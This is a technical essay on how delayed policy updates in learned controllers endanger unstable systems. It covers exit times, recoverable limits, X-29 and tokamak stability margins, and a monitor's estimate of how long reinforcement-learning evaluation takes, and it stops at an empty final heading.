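# Delayed policy updates as a safety risk in unstable systems

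## Learned policies, unstable systems and safe states

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads the condition of a system and acts on it, many times a second in a robot, perhaps every few minutes in a building's cooling plant. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Engineers have long derived policies from equations, but some controllers now learn theirs by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A learned policy can become unsuitable if parts wear out, the load changes, or the simulator turns out to have been wrong. A person or program then has to find a better policy, test it and install it, and the controller keeps using the old one in the meantime. This delay is only a nuisance for many systems, but it is dangerous in an unstable system, one whose deviations grow by themselves unless the controller counteracts them. Such a system can leave its safe states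 during the wait and go so far that no later policy will bring it back.

### State, policy and value

The usual teaching example is a pole on a cart. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a small simulation for trying out learning programs, the pole stands on a hinge without a motor and the cart runs along a frictionless track. At each step the controller must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. "Push towards the side the pole leans" is a policy, though a crude one, because it gives an action for every state. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. The controller earns one point of reward for each step until then, up to 500 steps.

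The value of a state is the total reward the controller can expect from that state onward if it keeps its current policy. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that v(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where E is the average over random outcomes. Without the discount, the value of a state in *Cart Pole* is roughly the number of steps the pole will stay up. A state in which the pole leans five degrees might have a value in the hundreds under a good policy and a value of ten under a bad one, so a controller that changes its policy has to recalculate its values.

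### How a policy gets better

Learning alternates between policy evaluation, which estimates the value of each state under the current policy, and policy improvement, which uses those values to compute a better policy. The chapter *Dynamic Programming* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning describes the simplest version. Evaluation starts from an arbitrary guess and sweeps through all the states, replacing each estimate with the expected next reward plus the discounted estimate for the state that follows. The estimates reach the true values only in the limit, so in practice the program stops when a sweep changes no estimate by more than a small threshold. Improvement then picks, for each state, the action with the highest expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the state that follows.

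By the policy improvement theorem, the new policy's expected return is at least as high as the old one's from every state, and strictly higher from at least one state unless the old policy was already optimal. With finitely many states and actions, alternating between evaluation and improvement therefore reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds. This guarantee covers the number of rounds, not the time they take, so it does not account for a pole that keeps falling during the calculation. It also assumes exact values and a perfect model of the system.

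*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car. In each episode, the robot follows one policy for a fixed number of steps, and then a person returns it to a starting position. Between episodes, the program adds the new data to its stored experience and updates its value estimates many times and the policy less often. The race car's episodes last 250 steps at 60 steps a second, so its policy stays fixed for about four seconds, however badly the car is doing. This is tolerable in the laboratory because a person resets the car, but a machine in service gets no reset.

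Learning of this kind is still the exception. As and colleagues observe that in most robotic systems all the learning happens offline, in a simulator or on recorded demonstrations. Engineers then gather records, retrain the system, and send out a new version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024) distinguishes "learning AI", which can go on learning in operation, from "learned AI", which is fixed, and in its roadmap it calls for a separate method of safety assurance for each. Both kinds act on the old policy until the next one arrives, which may take seconds for a controller that learns on board and weeks for a fixed one.

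### What the update delay consists of

A policy becomes unsuitable when the system it controls no longer matches the one on which it worked well. Damage, wear and new loads all cause such a mismatch. An error in the training simulator can also cause one, which is then present from the start of service; As and colleagues expect a policy from a simulator to perform suboptimally on the real machine. Learning can also make a policy unsuitable. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the regulator's warning that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile".

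The update delay runs from the moment the policy becomes unsuitable to the moment its replacement is in force. If someone hangs a weight on the pole during a run, the controller must first detect the change, which it can do only from a difference in the pole's motion. It must then collect data on the weighted pole, evaluate the old policy on those data and compute an improved one. Someone or something must then check the new policy and install it. The delay is the total time these six steps take, and a faster processor shortens only some of them.

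The need to collect new data can make the delay in a policy update hard to predict. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) distinguishes between updates made because the designers want to try a new policy, because the reward has changed, and because the environment has changed. If the environment is the same, the learner can keep its knowledge of which states follow which, and a monitor can estimate how long the new evaluation will take. If the environment has changed, that knowledge is no longer valid, and the monitor can give only a very conservative worst-case estimate until the learner has gathered enough new experience. The estimate is therefore poorest after damage or a change of surroundings, when an operator would most want it.

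Checking a new policy also takes time, because a safety proof for the old policy does not carry over. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) handles a forbidden region that appears after deployment by replacing the policy and the proof only around that region. The resulting theorem covers trajectories that start from the initial states and follow the repaired policy, so the guarantee does not apply until that policy is installed. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) addresses the wait by keeping the system in a smaller part of the old safe region while a computer recalculates where the system can stay safe. This is sensible if the old policy, or a backup controller, can still hold the system there.

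Delayed policy updates are easy to confuse with two other delays, observation delay and action delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) defines an observation delay as one in which the controller receives an earlier state, s(t − τ), instead of the present state s(t). With an action delay, the command that takes effect now is one the controller issued earlier. Even a small delay of either kind can destabilise an otherwise stable system. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023) studied a case with both delays, in which a small autonomous car follows another while a remote computer steers it over congested WiFi, so each command is based on an old position.

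These delays trouble a perfect policy as much as a poor one. If the camera on the cart is late, the controller pushes for where the pole was. If someone has hung a weight on the pole, the camera may be up to date and the motor instant, and the push is still wrong, every time, until a new policy arrives. The remedies differ accordingly. A controller can allow for a late observation by keeping a record of its recent commands and predicting the present state from them. No such prediction repairs a policy that gives the wrong action for the state it correctly sees. (The delays can add up, of course: a controller with late observations also notices a change later.)

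### Unstable systems and the sets that matter

*Control Theory, Second Edition* defines a stable system as one that tends to return to its equilibrium after a disturbance, and an unstable system as one that deviates further. A hanging pendulum is stable, while an upright pole is unstable. Near equilibrium, an unstable system's deviation typically grows like e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate, so it doubles every 0.69/λ seconds. For a balanced stick with all its mass at the top, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) gives the growth rate as √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length, so shorter sticks fall faster. A one-metre stick has a growth rate of about 3 per second, which means its deviation doubles every 0.22 seconds. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, reached a growth rate of 6 per second in some flight conditions, and no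 pilot could be expected to fly it for long without automatic help.

Unstable systems can diverge slowly. Recht's *Updates on Policy Gradients* uses a toy model of three server racks that heat themselves and each other. Without cooling, a deviation in one rack grows by 1 per cent per step, while the fastest-growing combination of deviations across the racks grows by about 2.4 per cent per step and doubles in 29 steps. A small modelling error is dangerous here because a learner that estimates a rack's growth factor at 0.99 instead of 1.01 will treat the rack as stable and cool it too little.

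A policy is stabilising if disturbances die out under it. The pole is still unstable on its own, but the pole and controller together form a stable system. Disturbances grow again if the policy is removed, or if the pole changes so much that the policy no longer stabilises it.

The safe set is the first of three sets of states that matter here. It contains the states the system is allowed to be in. In *Cart Pole*, these are the states where the pole leans at most 12 degrees and the cart is within 2.4 units of the middle. For the car of Narasimhan and colleagues, they are the states with enough distance to the car in front. Being in the safe set means only that the system is within its limits now. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a work on provably safe policy updates, defines a safe action as one that guarantees a safe next state. This is enough for many tasks, but it may not be for a pole. A pole that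 leans 10 degrees and is falling fast is in the safe set and may still be in it at the next step, even though no action can keep it from passing 12 degrees.

An invariant set is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under a given policy. If such a set lies wholly within the safe set, the policy can stay in use for as long as nothing changes. The recoverable set contains the states from which some permitted sequence of actions can still bring the system back to safety. It depends on the system and the strength of its motors, not on the policy in use. This set is limited because, as Stein explains, every motor has a maximum force. Far enough from balance, the system's tendency to diverge exceeds that force, and the deviation grows whatever the controller does. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021)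 likewise notes that if the starting deviation is too large, there may be no policy that ensures safety.

The safe set and the recoverable set overlap but are not identical. The fast-falling pole at 10 degrees is safe but unrecoverable. At 13 degrees, the rules of *Cart Pole* end the run, though a real cart with a strong motor might still right the pole.

### Non-optimal is not the same as unsafe

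A non-optimal policy earns less reward than the best possible one, but this doesn't show whether it is safe. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho propose a ratio between the value of the current policy and that of the optimal one, and remark that a policy may be close enough to the optimum not to be worth changing. Their ratio measures reward, so a policy could score tolerably for some time while the system drifts towards an unsafe state.

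One of Recht's racks, considered without its neighbours, is enough to show this. Let x be its deviation from the desired temperature in degrees, which grows by 1 per cent per step without cooling, and let the fan remove k degrees for each degree of deviation. The next deviation is (1.01 − k)x. Recht's cost is x² plus 1,000 times the square of the cooling, because fan power is expensive. The table compares three policies, each starting from a deviation of one degree. The last column adds a steady disturbance of up to one degree per step.

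| Cooling k | Deviation per step | Cost of first 20 steps | Total cost | Largest deviation with disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.51 | 339 | 339 | about 2 degrees |
| 0.042 (cheapest overall) | × 0.968 | 32 | 44 | about 31 degrees |
| 0.005 | × 1.005 | 23 | unlimited | unlimited |

The heavy-handed policy with k = 0.5 has nearly eight times the control cost of the optimal policy, but it can run indefinitely. The policy with k = 0.005 fails to stabilise the rack, yet it has the lowest cost of the three over the first 20 steps, so anyone who judged by early cost would install it. If the rack must stay within 10 degrees, a persistent disturbance can push it past that limit under the optimal policy, but never under the policy with k = 0.5. Safety is therefore a separate requirement from low cost, and many policies may meet it. *SafeAdapt* works with a region of policy parameters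 in which every policy is safe.

A better policy's existence does not by itself make replacement urgent, but a policy that does not stabilise the system can safely stay in force only for a limited time. Its exit time is the time until the state leaves the safe set under that policy. For the rack with k = 0.005, starting one degree off and otherwise undisturbed, the exit time is about 460 steps if the limit is 10 degrees. A replacement that arrives after 100 steps finds a deviation of 1.6 degrees and can remove it easily. One that arrives after 500 steps finds a deviation of 12 degrees, and whether it can still correct this depends on how much heat the fan can remove at full power. Assessing any learned controller of an unstable system therefore requires checking whether the update delay is shorter than the exit time and, if it is not, whether the state can still return to the safe set when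 the new policy arrives.

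## How fast the state leaves the safe set, and when it can still return

For a system with one variable, the exit time and the limit of recovery both follow from a single equation. Let x be the deviation from balance and u the controller's input, and let the deviation change at the rate x′ = ax + bu. Here a is the system's own growth rate, which is positive for an unstable system, and b is the strength with which the input acts. The input cannot exceed some maximum u_max in either direction. (A pole on a cart needs more than one variable, since it has momentum as well as an angle, but the reasoning is easier to follow without that.)

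### The exit time

Suppose the controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, so that u = −kx. The equation becomes x′ = (a − bk)x. If bk exceeds a, deviations die out and the policy is stabilising. If bk falls short of a, the deviation grows at the rate λ = a − bk, and after t seconds a starting deviation x₀ has become x₀e^(λt). Setting this equal to the safe limit x_s gives

exit time = (1/λ) ln(x_s/x₀).

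The 460 steps for the undercooled server rack come from the same calculation, with steps in place of seconds.

The rate λ depends on both the system and the policy, and it can differ a good deal from a. With the controller switched off, λ equals a. If the controller pushes in the right direction but too weakly, λ lies between zero and a. If it pushes in the wrong direction, λ is larger than a. In a system with a = 1 per second and a policy with bk = 1.5, deviations shrink at 0.5 per second. If the motor then loses two thirds of its effect, bk drops to 0.5 and deviations grow at 0.5 per second, even though the policy has not changed.

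### The recoverable limit and the return time

When a better policy arrives, the most it can do at first is push back with full force. The deviation then changes at the rate x′ = ax − b·u_max, which is negative only while x is smaller than

x_r = b·u_max/a.

A full push reduces the deviation only if the deviation is below the recoverable limit. Above that limit, the deviation keeps growing despite the full push, and it grows faster as it gets larger.

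No policy can remove this limit. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) includes a theorem that, in the one-variable case, a controller can stabilise the system from every starting state if its input is unlimited, but not under any finite bound on the input. Stein's point about limited motor force extends this to linear systems of any size, and he adds that the same holds when the bound is on how fast the input can change.

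The strength b appears in both calculations. When the motor loses two thirds of its effect, the recoverable limit also falls by two thirds, so a single fault can make the policy unsuitable and shrink the region from which a new policy could recover.

Let x₁ be the deviation at the moment the new policy comes into force, and suppose it lies between x_s and x_r. Under a full push, the gap between the deviation and the recoverable limit grows like e^(at), starting from x_r − x₁. The state is back in the safe set when that gap has reached x_r − x_s, so

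return time = (1/a) ln((x_r − x_s)/(x_r − x₁)).

The return starts slowly and speeds up, because the divergence weakens as the deviation shrinks. If x₁ is just below x_r, the push barely exceeds the divergence at first, and the return can take arbitrarily long. The formula gives the shortest possible return time because it assumes full force until the state is safe again, so a gentler policy takes longer.

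### A worked example

Let a be 1 per second, λ 0.5 per second, the starting deviation 0.1, the safe limit 1 and the recoverable limit 2. The state leaves the safe set after 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.6 seconds. Whether it can return depends on when the new policy arrives.

| New policy in force at | Deviation at that moment | Return time | Total time outside the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | 0.74 | none needed | none |
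| 5.0 s | 1.22 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 5.5 s | 1.56 | 0.8 s | 1.7 s |
| 5.9 s | 1.91 | 2.4 s | 3.7 s |
| 5.99 s | 1.999 | 6.5 s | 7.9 s |
| 6.0 s | 2.01 | no return | permanent |

The system recovers if the old policy is replaced at 5.9 seconds, but not if it is replaced at 6.0 seconds. Little in the controller's behaviour would warn an operator of this, because under the old policy the controller is using only half its force when the deviation passes the recoverable limit, and so still appears able to correct it.

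How much the time outside the safe set matters depends on what the safe limit represents. If it is a wall, the accident happens at 4.6 seconds and the recoverable limit is irrelevant. If it is a temperature that the equipment can tolerate for a few seconds, recovery is possible until (1/λ) ln(x_r/x₀), here 5.99 seconds. If the recoverable limit lies inside the safe set, recovery becomes impossible while every reading is still within limits, as with the pole that leans 10 degrees and is falling fast.

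### Why extra margin buys so little time

The exit time depends only logarithmically on the safe limit and the starting deviation. In the example, doubling the safe limit or halving the starting deviation adds 1.4 seconds. Doubling the exit time to 9.2 seconds would require a safe limit ten times as wide.

A stronger motor is a poor way to compensate for a slow update, because each further second of waiting multiplies the deviation by 1.65. Compared with a wait of 6 seconds, the controller would need more than seven times the force to recover after 10 seconds, and about 1,100 times the force after 20 seconds.

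Reducing λ is far more effective, because the exit time is inversely proportional to it. Raising bk from 0.5 to 0.75 still leaves the system unstable, but it halves λ to 0.25 and so doubles the exit time. A crude correction made early can therefore extend the exit time as much as a tenfold widening of the safe set. This assumes that someone knows which way to correct, but shortly after an unexpected fault, they may not.

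### Noise, loads and further variables

Starting closer to balance delays the exit from the safe set less than the formula predicts, because real systems are always subject to some disturbance. The formula implies that a system starting exactly in balance never leaves the safe set. If a steady push of 0.05 units per second acts on the example from perfect balance, however, the state leaves after 4.8 seconds, hardly later than from a starting deviation of 0.1.

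A steady load also uses up part of the available force. If a load of size d pushes the deviation outwards, the recoverable limit on that side falls from b·u_max/a to (b·u_max − d)/a. In *Stability Boundaries for Command Augmentation Systems*, Shrivastava worked out the corresponding effect in two variables for aircraft that are unstable without their controls. The limit of recovery is then a curve in the plane of the two variables. In most cases the region inside it is largest when the pilot commands no change, shrinks as the command grows, and vanishes once holding the commanded condition needs more control than the surfaces can supply. For aircraft whose deviations oscillate as they grow, the boundary breaks open abruptly at some command instead of shrinking away. The distance to the limit depends on what the aircraft is doing, and a safety monitor that watches a single variable can misjudge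 it.

Limits on how fast the controls can move do similar harm. Stein simulated an X-29 controller with rate-limited control surfaces and gave it increasingly large step commands. The aircraft overshot small commands by about 100 per cent but settled. Once the commands were large enough to drive the surfaces at their maximum rate, a slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge. Stein blames the same mechanism for the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen prototype.

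### Measured limits in fusion machines

Engineers have measured recoverable limits directly in tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold a hot plasma in a magnetic field. A tall, narrow plasma is vertically unstable and, without control, drifts up or down into the wall. In *Experimental Vertical Stability Studies for ITER Performance and Design Guidance*, Humphreys, Casper and colleagues define the "maximum controllable displacement" as the largest drift that full control power can still reverse. The procedure for measuring it is much like the worked example: operators switch off the vertical control, let the plasma drift, and then command full power against the motion.

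The paper's formula for this limit has the same form as x_r, with an extra factor of e^(−γT), where T is the power supply's response time. Apart from that factor, the limit is proportional to the maximum voltage and roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate γ. In the one-variable model, the deviation grows by a factor of e^(γT) during the response time, so the largest deviation that can still be corrected is smaller by the same factor.

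Across four plasmas in the American machine Alcator C-Mod, the growth rate nearly doubled, from 210 to 410 per second, while the calculated limit shrank by a factor of 3.5, from 2.8 to 0.8 centimetres. At 410 per second, a drift doubles in 1.7 milliseconds. Humphreys and colleagues report a high likelihood of losing control at that growth rate, even though 0.8 centimetres is eight times the typical noise in the position signal. In another machine, DIII-D, operators steadily stretched the plasma until they lost control of it, at a calculated limit of 1 centimetre, or about twice the noise.

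Measured limits tended to be lower than calculated ones. On Alcator C-Mod at the highest growth rate tested, the plasma could recover from a displacement of at most between 0 and 5 per cent of its minor radius (the radius of the ring's cross-section), while the calculated limit was up to 10 per cent. On a third machine, NSTX, the measured limit was 15 to 24 centimetres and the calculated one was 40. Humphreys and colleagues found that gap too large for noise to explain. They suspected errors in the model of the machine's metal structure and nonlinear effects when the plasma touched the wall. The true x_r of a real system will probably be smaller than the calculated value. For ITER, the large international tokamak, they asked for a limit above 5 per cent of the minor radius. The design they examined had a limit of about 2 per cent in one demanding condition, a level at which existing machines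 were sure to lose control.

### How wrong a policy may be: the X-29

When a deviation grows without oscillating, aircraft engineers call its growth rate the unstable pole, p, measured in radians per second. The X-29's figure of 6 applies at the point for which its designers sized the controls, where a deviation doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* re-examines six detailed NASA models of the aircraft, covering three flight conditions, each with the normal digital controller and with the simpler analogue backup.

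| Flight condition | Controller | Unstable pole (per second) | Doubling time | Gain at which stability is lost | Peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | digital | 1.51 | 0.46 s | 33% | 1.3 |
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | backup | 1.52 | 0.46 s | 47% | 1.3 |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | digital | 2.86 | 0.24 s | 37% | 1.8 |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | backup | 3.05 | 0.23 s | 40% | 1.7 |
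| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | digital | 5.12 | 0.14 s | 46% | 2.7 |
| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | backup | 5.18 | 0.13 s | 61% | 2.0 |

The fifth column restates the low-side gain margin, which is how far the gain, or strength of the control loop's response, can fall before the aircraft becomes unstable again. In the one-variable model the policy stabilises the system as long as bk exceeds a, so the gain can fall to the fraction a/(bk) of its normal value. For the backup at Mach 0.90, Grauer gives the margin as −4.3 decibels, or about 61 per cent of normal gain. If icing or damage reduced the control surfaces' effect by 40 per cent, the backup policy could no longer stabilise the aircraft, even with the computer working normally.

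Too much gain also destabilises the aircraft. With the digital controller at Mach 0.90, the aircraft stays stable between 46 and 178 per cent of normal gain, which roughly indicates how wrong that policy can be before control is lost. Military aircraft are usually required to tolerate a gain change of 6 decibels in either direction, or roughly half to double the normal gain. However, Grauer points out that these margins cover only one kind of error at a time. A moderate loss of gain combined with a moderate extra lag can destabilise an aircraft that would remain stable with either alone.

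A gain margin does not measure how soon the aircraft would be lost. Just beyond the margin, deviations grow slowly and the state takes a long time to leave the safe set. With no feedback at the design point, a deviation would grow about 400-fold in a second if nothing stopped it, so it goes from a tenth of its limit to the limit in 0.38 seconds. That is too short a time to collect data and compute a new policy. The X-29 did not depend on doing so. Stein notes that it carried three backup channels with very basic control laws, already built in analogue electronics.

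### Stein's argument from the Bode integral

Better design could not have widened the X-29's margins by much. Stein argued this in *Respect the Unstable*, a lecture of December 1989 that appeared in print in 2003, with a result that Hendrik Bode had derived for amplifiers in the 1940s. The result concerns sensitivity, written |S(jω)|, which compares the effect of a disturbance of frequency ω with feedback and without it. Where sensitivity is below 1, the controller suppresses the disturbance. Where it is above 1, the controller amplifies it. For an aircraft with one unstable pole p and a controller that has none of its own,

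∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = πp,

and this holds for every stabilising controller. For a stable system the right-hand side is zero.

A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must therefore amplify them at others, and in an unstable system the amplification must exceed the suppression by πp. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy call this the waterbed effect in *What's New is What's Old* and give an example from a stable system, the loop that controls a satellite's reaction wheel. Making that controller 50% faster improved its response to slow disturbances, but it raised the peak sensitivity from 1.92 to 3.29 and reduced the amount by which the gain could safely increase from 7.8 to 4.0 decibels. A policy that gets more reward in ordinary operation may likewise tolerate less error than the one it replaces.

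One might hope to spread the amplification thinly over an endless range of high frequencies. Stein replies that real hardware responds predictably only up to some frequency, the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and that all the trading must take place below it. He assumes the best plausible shape for the sensitivity. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the range in which the aircraft should perform well, stays flat at a peak M from there to Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond. Putting this shape into the integral gives Ωₐ ln M − Ω₁ = πp, or

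M = e^((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the peak is about 1.7. The military standard also required a phase margin (how much extra lag the loop can tolerate) of 45 degrees, and a peak of 1.7 is too high to guarantee that. The best loop of this shape that Stein could construct reached 35 degrees. He recalls that several design teams argued over whose method was at fault before they accepted that the limit came from the aircraft itself, and it flew only because the authorities relaxed the standard. His rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, and the X-29's was less than seven times.

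The same calculation explains why people cannot balance short sticks. Stein puts the available bandwidth of a human balancer at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12.5, the lowest possible peak is about 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick. With a peak of 4.2, even a small error in the response is enough to drop the stick.

Grauer confirmed the bandwidth of 40 radians per second but not Stein's explanation that fuselage bending and the flight computer's sampling rate limited it. According to NASA's documents, the first bending modes began at about 70 radians per second, and the computer was fast enough. The bottleneck was the actuators that move the control surfaces, which begin to lag at about 20. In one of the models, the actuators and airframe alone gave a bandwidth of about 25, and sensors and filters reduced it to 16. Lead compensation, a part of the control law that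 acts on the rate of change, then raised it to 40. This evidence suggests that available bandwidth depends partly on the policy, whereas Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware. An update to a learned controller could therefore lower the bandwidth without any change to the machine.

Grauer made this correction while preparing the X-59, a supersonic aircraft that NASA and Lockheed Martin designed for a quieter sonic boom. Its worst unstable pole is about 3.1, half the X-29's, and a deviation doubles in 0.22 seconds. Control is not much easier, though, because the structure starts to bend at about 33 radians per second, which leaves less room for the lead compensation that helped the X-29. Stein's formula predicted the X-59's margins poorly. It was too optimistic when the bandwidth was guessed from the hardware, and a bound based on the peak sensitivity gave worse margins than the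 acceptable ones Grauer then calculated directly. Grauer concludes that the formula gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. It is perhaps best read as a lower bound on the peak. For the digital X-29 at Mach 0.90, it gives a peak of 1.6, while the detailed model gives 2.7.

Learned policies are subject to the same limits. In *The driver and the engineer*, Bernat, Chen and colleagues trained controllers for a small simulated system with adjustable instability, using one method that builds a model of the system and one that does not. Given enough data, both came close to the best possible policy. But the best possible policy had about ten times as much loss in the strongly unstable version as in the mild one. A user who did not know this might blame the learning program and wait for it to improve, even though little improvement is possible.

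### Loop delay has a different limit

Control theory also gives a limit on the observation or action delay an unstable system can tolerate, but this limit does not apply to the update delay. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) considers a delay that is always present in the control loop. It shows that if the system has a real unstable pole p, no single linear controller with a fixed rule can keep it stable for all loop delays from zero up to more than 2/p seconds. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives a general formula that also covers oscillating instabilities and reduces to 2/p in this case.

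Controllers can be designed to tolerate delays arbitrarily close to 2/p if p is the only unstable pole and the system never responds to a command by first moving the wrong way. Middleton and Miller warn that the controller they use to show this is impractical because it may tolerate hardly any other error. For the X-29 at Mach 0.90, the theoretical limit is 0.39 seconds, but the phase margin of the digital controller in Grauer's model corresponds to a tolerable extra delay of only about 0.04 seconds. The limit applies only to controllers with a fixed rule, since those whose rule varies over time can, in theory, tolerate any loop delay.

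The loop-delay limit, 2/p, does not depend on the starting deviation, safe limit or maximum force, but the exit time depends on at least two of these. In the worked example, where a is 1 per second, the loop-delay limit is 2 seconds. A new policy can arrive after 4 seconds without the state ever leaving the safe set, because the deviation starts at only 0.1 and the old policy slows its growth. If the deviation starts at 0.9, the state is outside the safe set after 0.2 seconds, and an update that takes one second would come too late to prevent this, even though one second is well under the loop-delay limit.

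## How long it takes to evaluate and improve a policy

A new policy must be ready by the exit time. Whether it can be depends largely on how long policy evaluation takes, because a learner needs a rough estimate of how well a policy performs before it can sensibly improve it. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, derived an estimate of how many transitions this evaluation takes. A transition is one step in which the controller acts and observes the next state.

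### From updates to transitions

Suppose the learner stores, for every pair of state and action, the expected discounted reward from taking that action in that state and following the policy afterwards. An update moves each stored value towards a new estimate, which is the next reward plus the discount factor γ times the stored value of the next pair. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that distance the value moves.

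Part of any error survives the update. The old value keeps a weight of 1 − α and brings its error along. The fresh estimate has a weight of α, and its error is at most γ times the largest old one, since the reward in it is known and only the later value is a guess. The largest error after a full update is therefore at most

1 − α + αγ = 1 − α(1 − γ)

times the largest error before it. The change from one update to the next shrinks at least as fast. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho treat the evaluation as finished when no value changes by more than a small threshold ε. If the first change is at most Δ, the number of full updates needed is

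M = ln(Δ/ε) / ln(1/(1 − α(1 − γ))).

For Δ they take the whole range of possible values, which is the highest reward minus the lowest, divided by 1 − γ.

A full update revises every pair at once, but a learner in operation revises only the pair it has just visited. The estimate assumes that M visits to each pair have the same effect as M full updates. The estimate is therefore M times the longest revisit time, which is the average number of transitions between visits to the rarest pair. If the system spends a fraction p of its time in a state and the policy picks an action there with probability q, the revisit time of that pair is 1/(pq).

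One very rare pair could make the estimate too long to be useful, so the method ignores pairs that occur less often than a chosen frequency ω. These pairs hardly affect the values, but ignoring them is questionable for safety because an unstable system under a good policy seldom comes near the edge of its safe set, where a wrong action does the most harm.

### The police patrol

The worked example in the TNO paper is a police department that sends one patrol car to the docks, the slums or the bus station in each of six hourly shifts a night. There are 18 states, one for each combination of hour and location, and the reward runs from 0 for no crime spotted to 3 for a very severe crime. After informants report that the criminals have changed their habits, the department wants to know how long the program will need to re-evaluate the department's current schedule of two shifts in the slums,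 one at the bus station and three at the docks.

With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.5, each update leaves at most 0.625 of the error. The largest possible first change is 3/0.5 = 6, and ε is 0.05, so M = ln 120 / ln 1.6 = 10.19. Each shift occurs once a night, so the revisit time is six transitions. The paper's answer is 62, but its formula rounds M up before multiplying, which would give 11 × 6 = 66. Getting 62 requires rounding up after multiplying, since 10.19 × 6 is 61.1. The example also sets ω to zero, which taken literally makes the estimate infinite, because a fixed schedule leaves two of the three actions in each state unused. The figure of 62 therefore also requires excluding those state-action pairs.

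In the simulation, the values settled after about 30 transitions, half the estimate. The estimate is high partly because it assumes too large a first change. If all values start at zero, the first update can change each of them by at most 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, which lowers the estimate to 49 transitions.

Sixty-two transitions take about ten nights of patrols, during which the city has a somewhat worse schedule than it could have had. A robot that acts 50 times a second completes 62 transitions in 1.24 seconds. In that time, a deviation that grows exponentially at 6 per second, the X-29's rate at its design point, grows about 1,700-fold. Even over the simulation's 30 transitions, it would grow 37-fold. In the uncooled server racks, the fastest-growing deviation gains 2.4 per cent per step, so it would grow only 4.3-fold over 62 steps.

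The patrol's discount factor is also unusually low for control. At γ = 0.5, an event ten steps ahead gets about a thousandth of its full weight, so a pole falling that far ahead would barely affect a controller's choices. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) used 0.99 to train simulated robots. The table applies the TNO formula to higher discount factors and slower learning, keeping the patrol example's rewards, threshold and revisit time.

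| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Full updates | Transitions | Time at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 10.2 | 62 | 1.2 seconds |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 82 | 493 | 9.9 seconds |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 1,156 | 6,934 | 2.3 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 8,695 | about 52,000 | 17 minutes |

Modern learners reuse stored data and so need fewer transitions than this, but they too take longer to estimate values that depend on rewards further in the future.

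### Why a changed environment has no estimate

The monitor can forecast the evaluation time after a change of policy or reward, but not after a change in the environment, because the revisit times come from the transition probabilities. These probabilities stay valid when the reward changes, as in the police example, and only the highest and lowest rewards in the formula change. If the environment changes, the old probabilities are wrong, so the monitor has no valid revisit times to multiply by M.

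The learner must therefore relearn the dynamics first. To check whether it has, the TNO monitor estimates how far off the values may be because data are scarce. In the example, it requires a bias below 5 per cent of each value and a spread below 2 per cent. It can report that the values have met these thresholds, but it cannot predict when they will. Until then, its only available estimate is M divided by ω, which gives about 10,200 transitions for the patrol when ω is 0.001. The only information this figure contains about the new environment is the range of rewards.

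The monitor's calculation also requires the learner to have tried every action in every state at least once. For a police department, this means a few wasted shifts. For a cart balancing a pole, it means moving the cart the wrong way under a leaning pole, so the forecast requires some data that nobody should collect on a real machine.

Improving a policy requires further data. A program that picks the actions with the highest estimated value tends to pick those it has overestimated, so it also tends to overestimate the value of the new policy. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho address this by splitting the recorded transitions. In their example, they use 5 per cent to compute the improved policy and the other 95 per cent to estimate its value.

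Their estimate covers only systems with finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy and learning rate, and rewards without randomness. They call the conversion from updates to visits a rough assumption, because real visits come in an uneven order and some values are then computed from neighbouring values that are still wrong. They leave neural networks to later work and make no claim about safety, having chosen to study the quality and speed of learning. A monitor built on their formula could show that an evaluation will finish on time by the policy's standards even though the pole has already fallen.

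### Which policies are stabilising along the way

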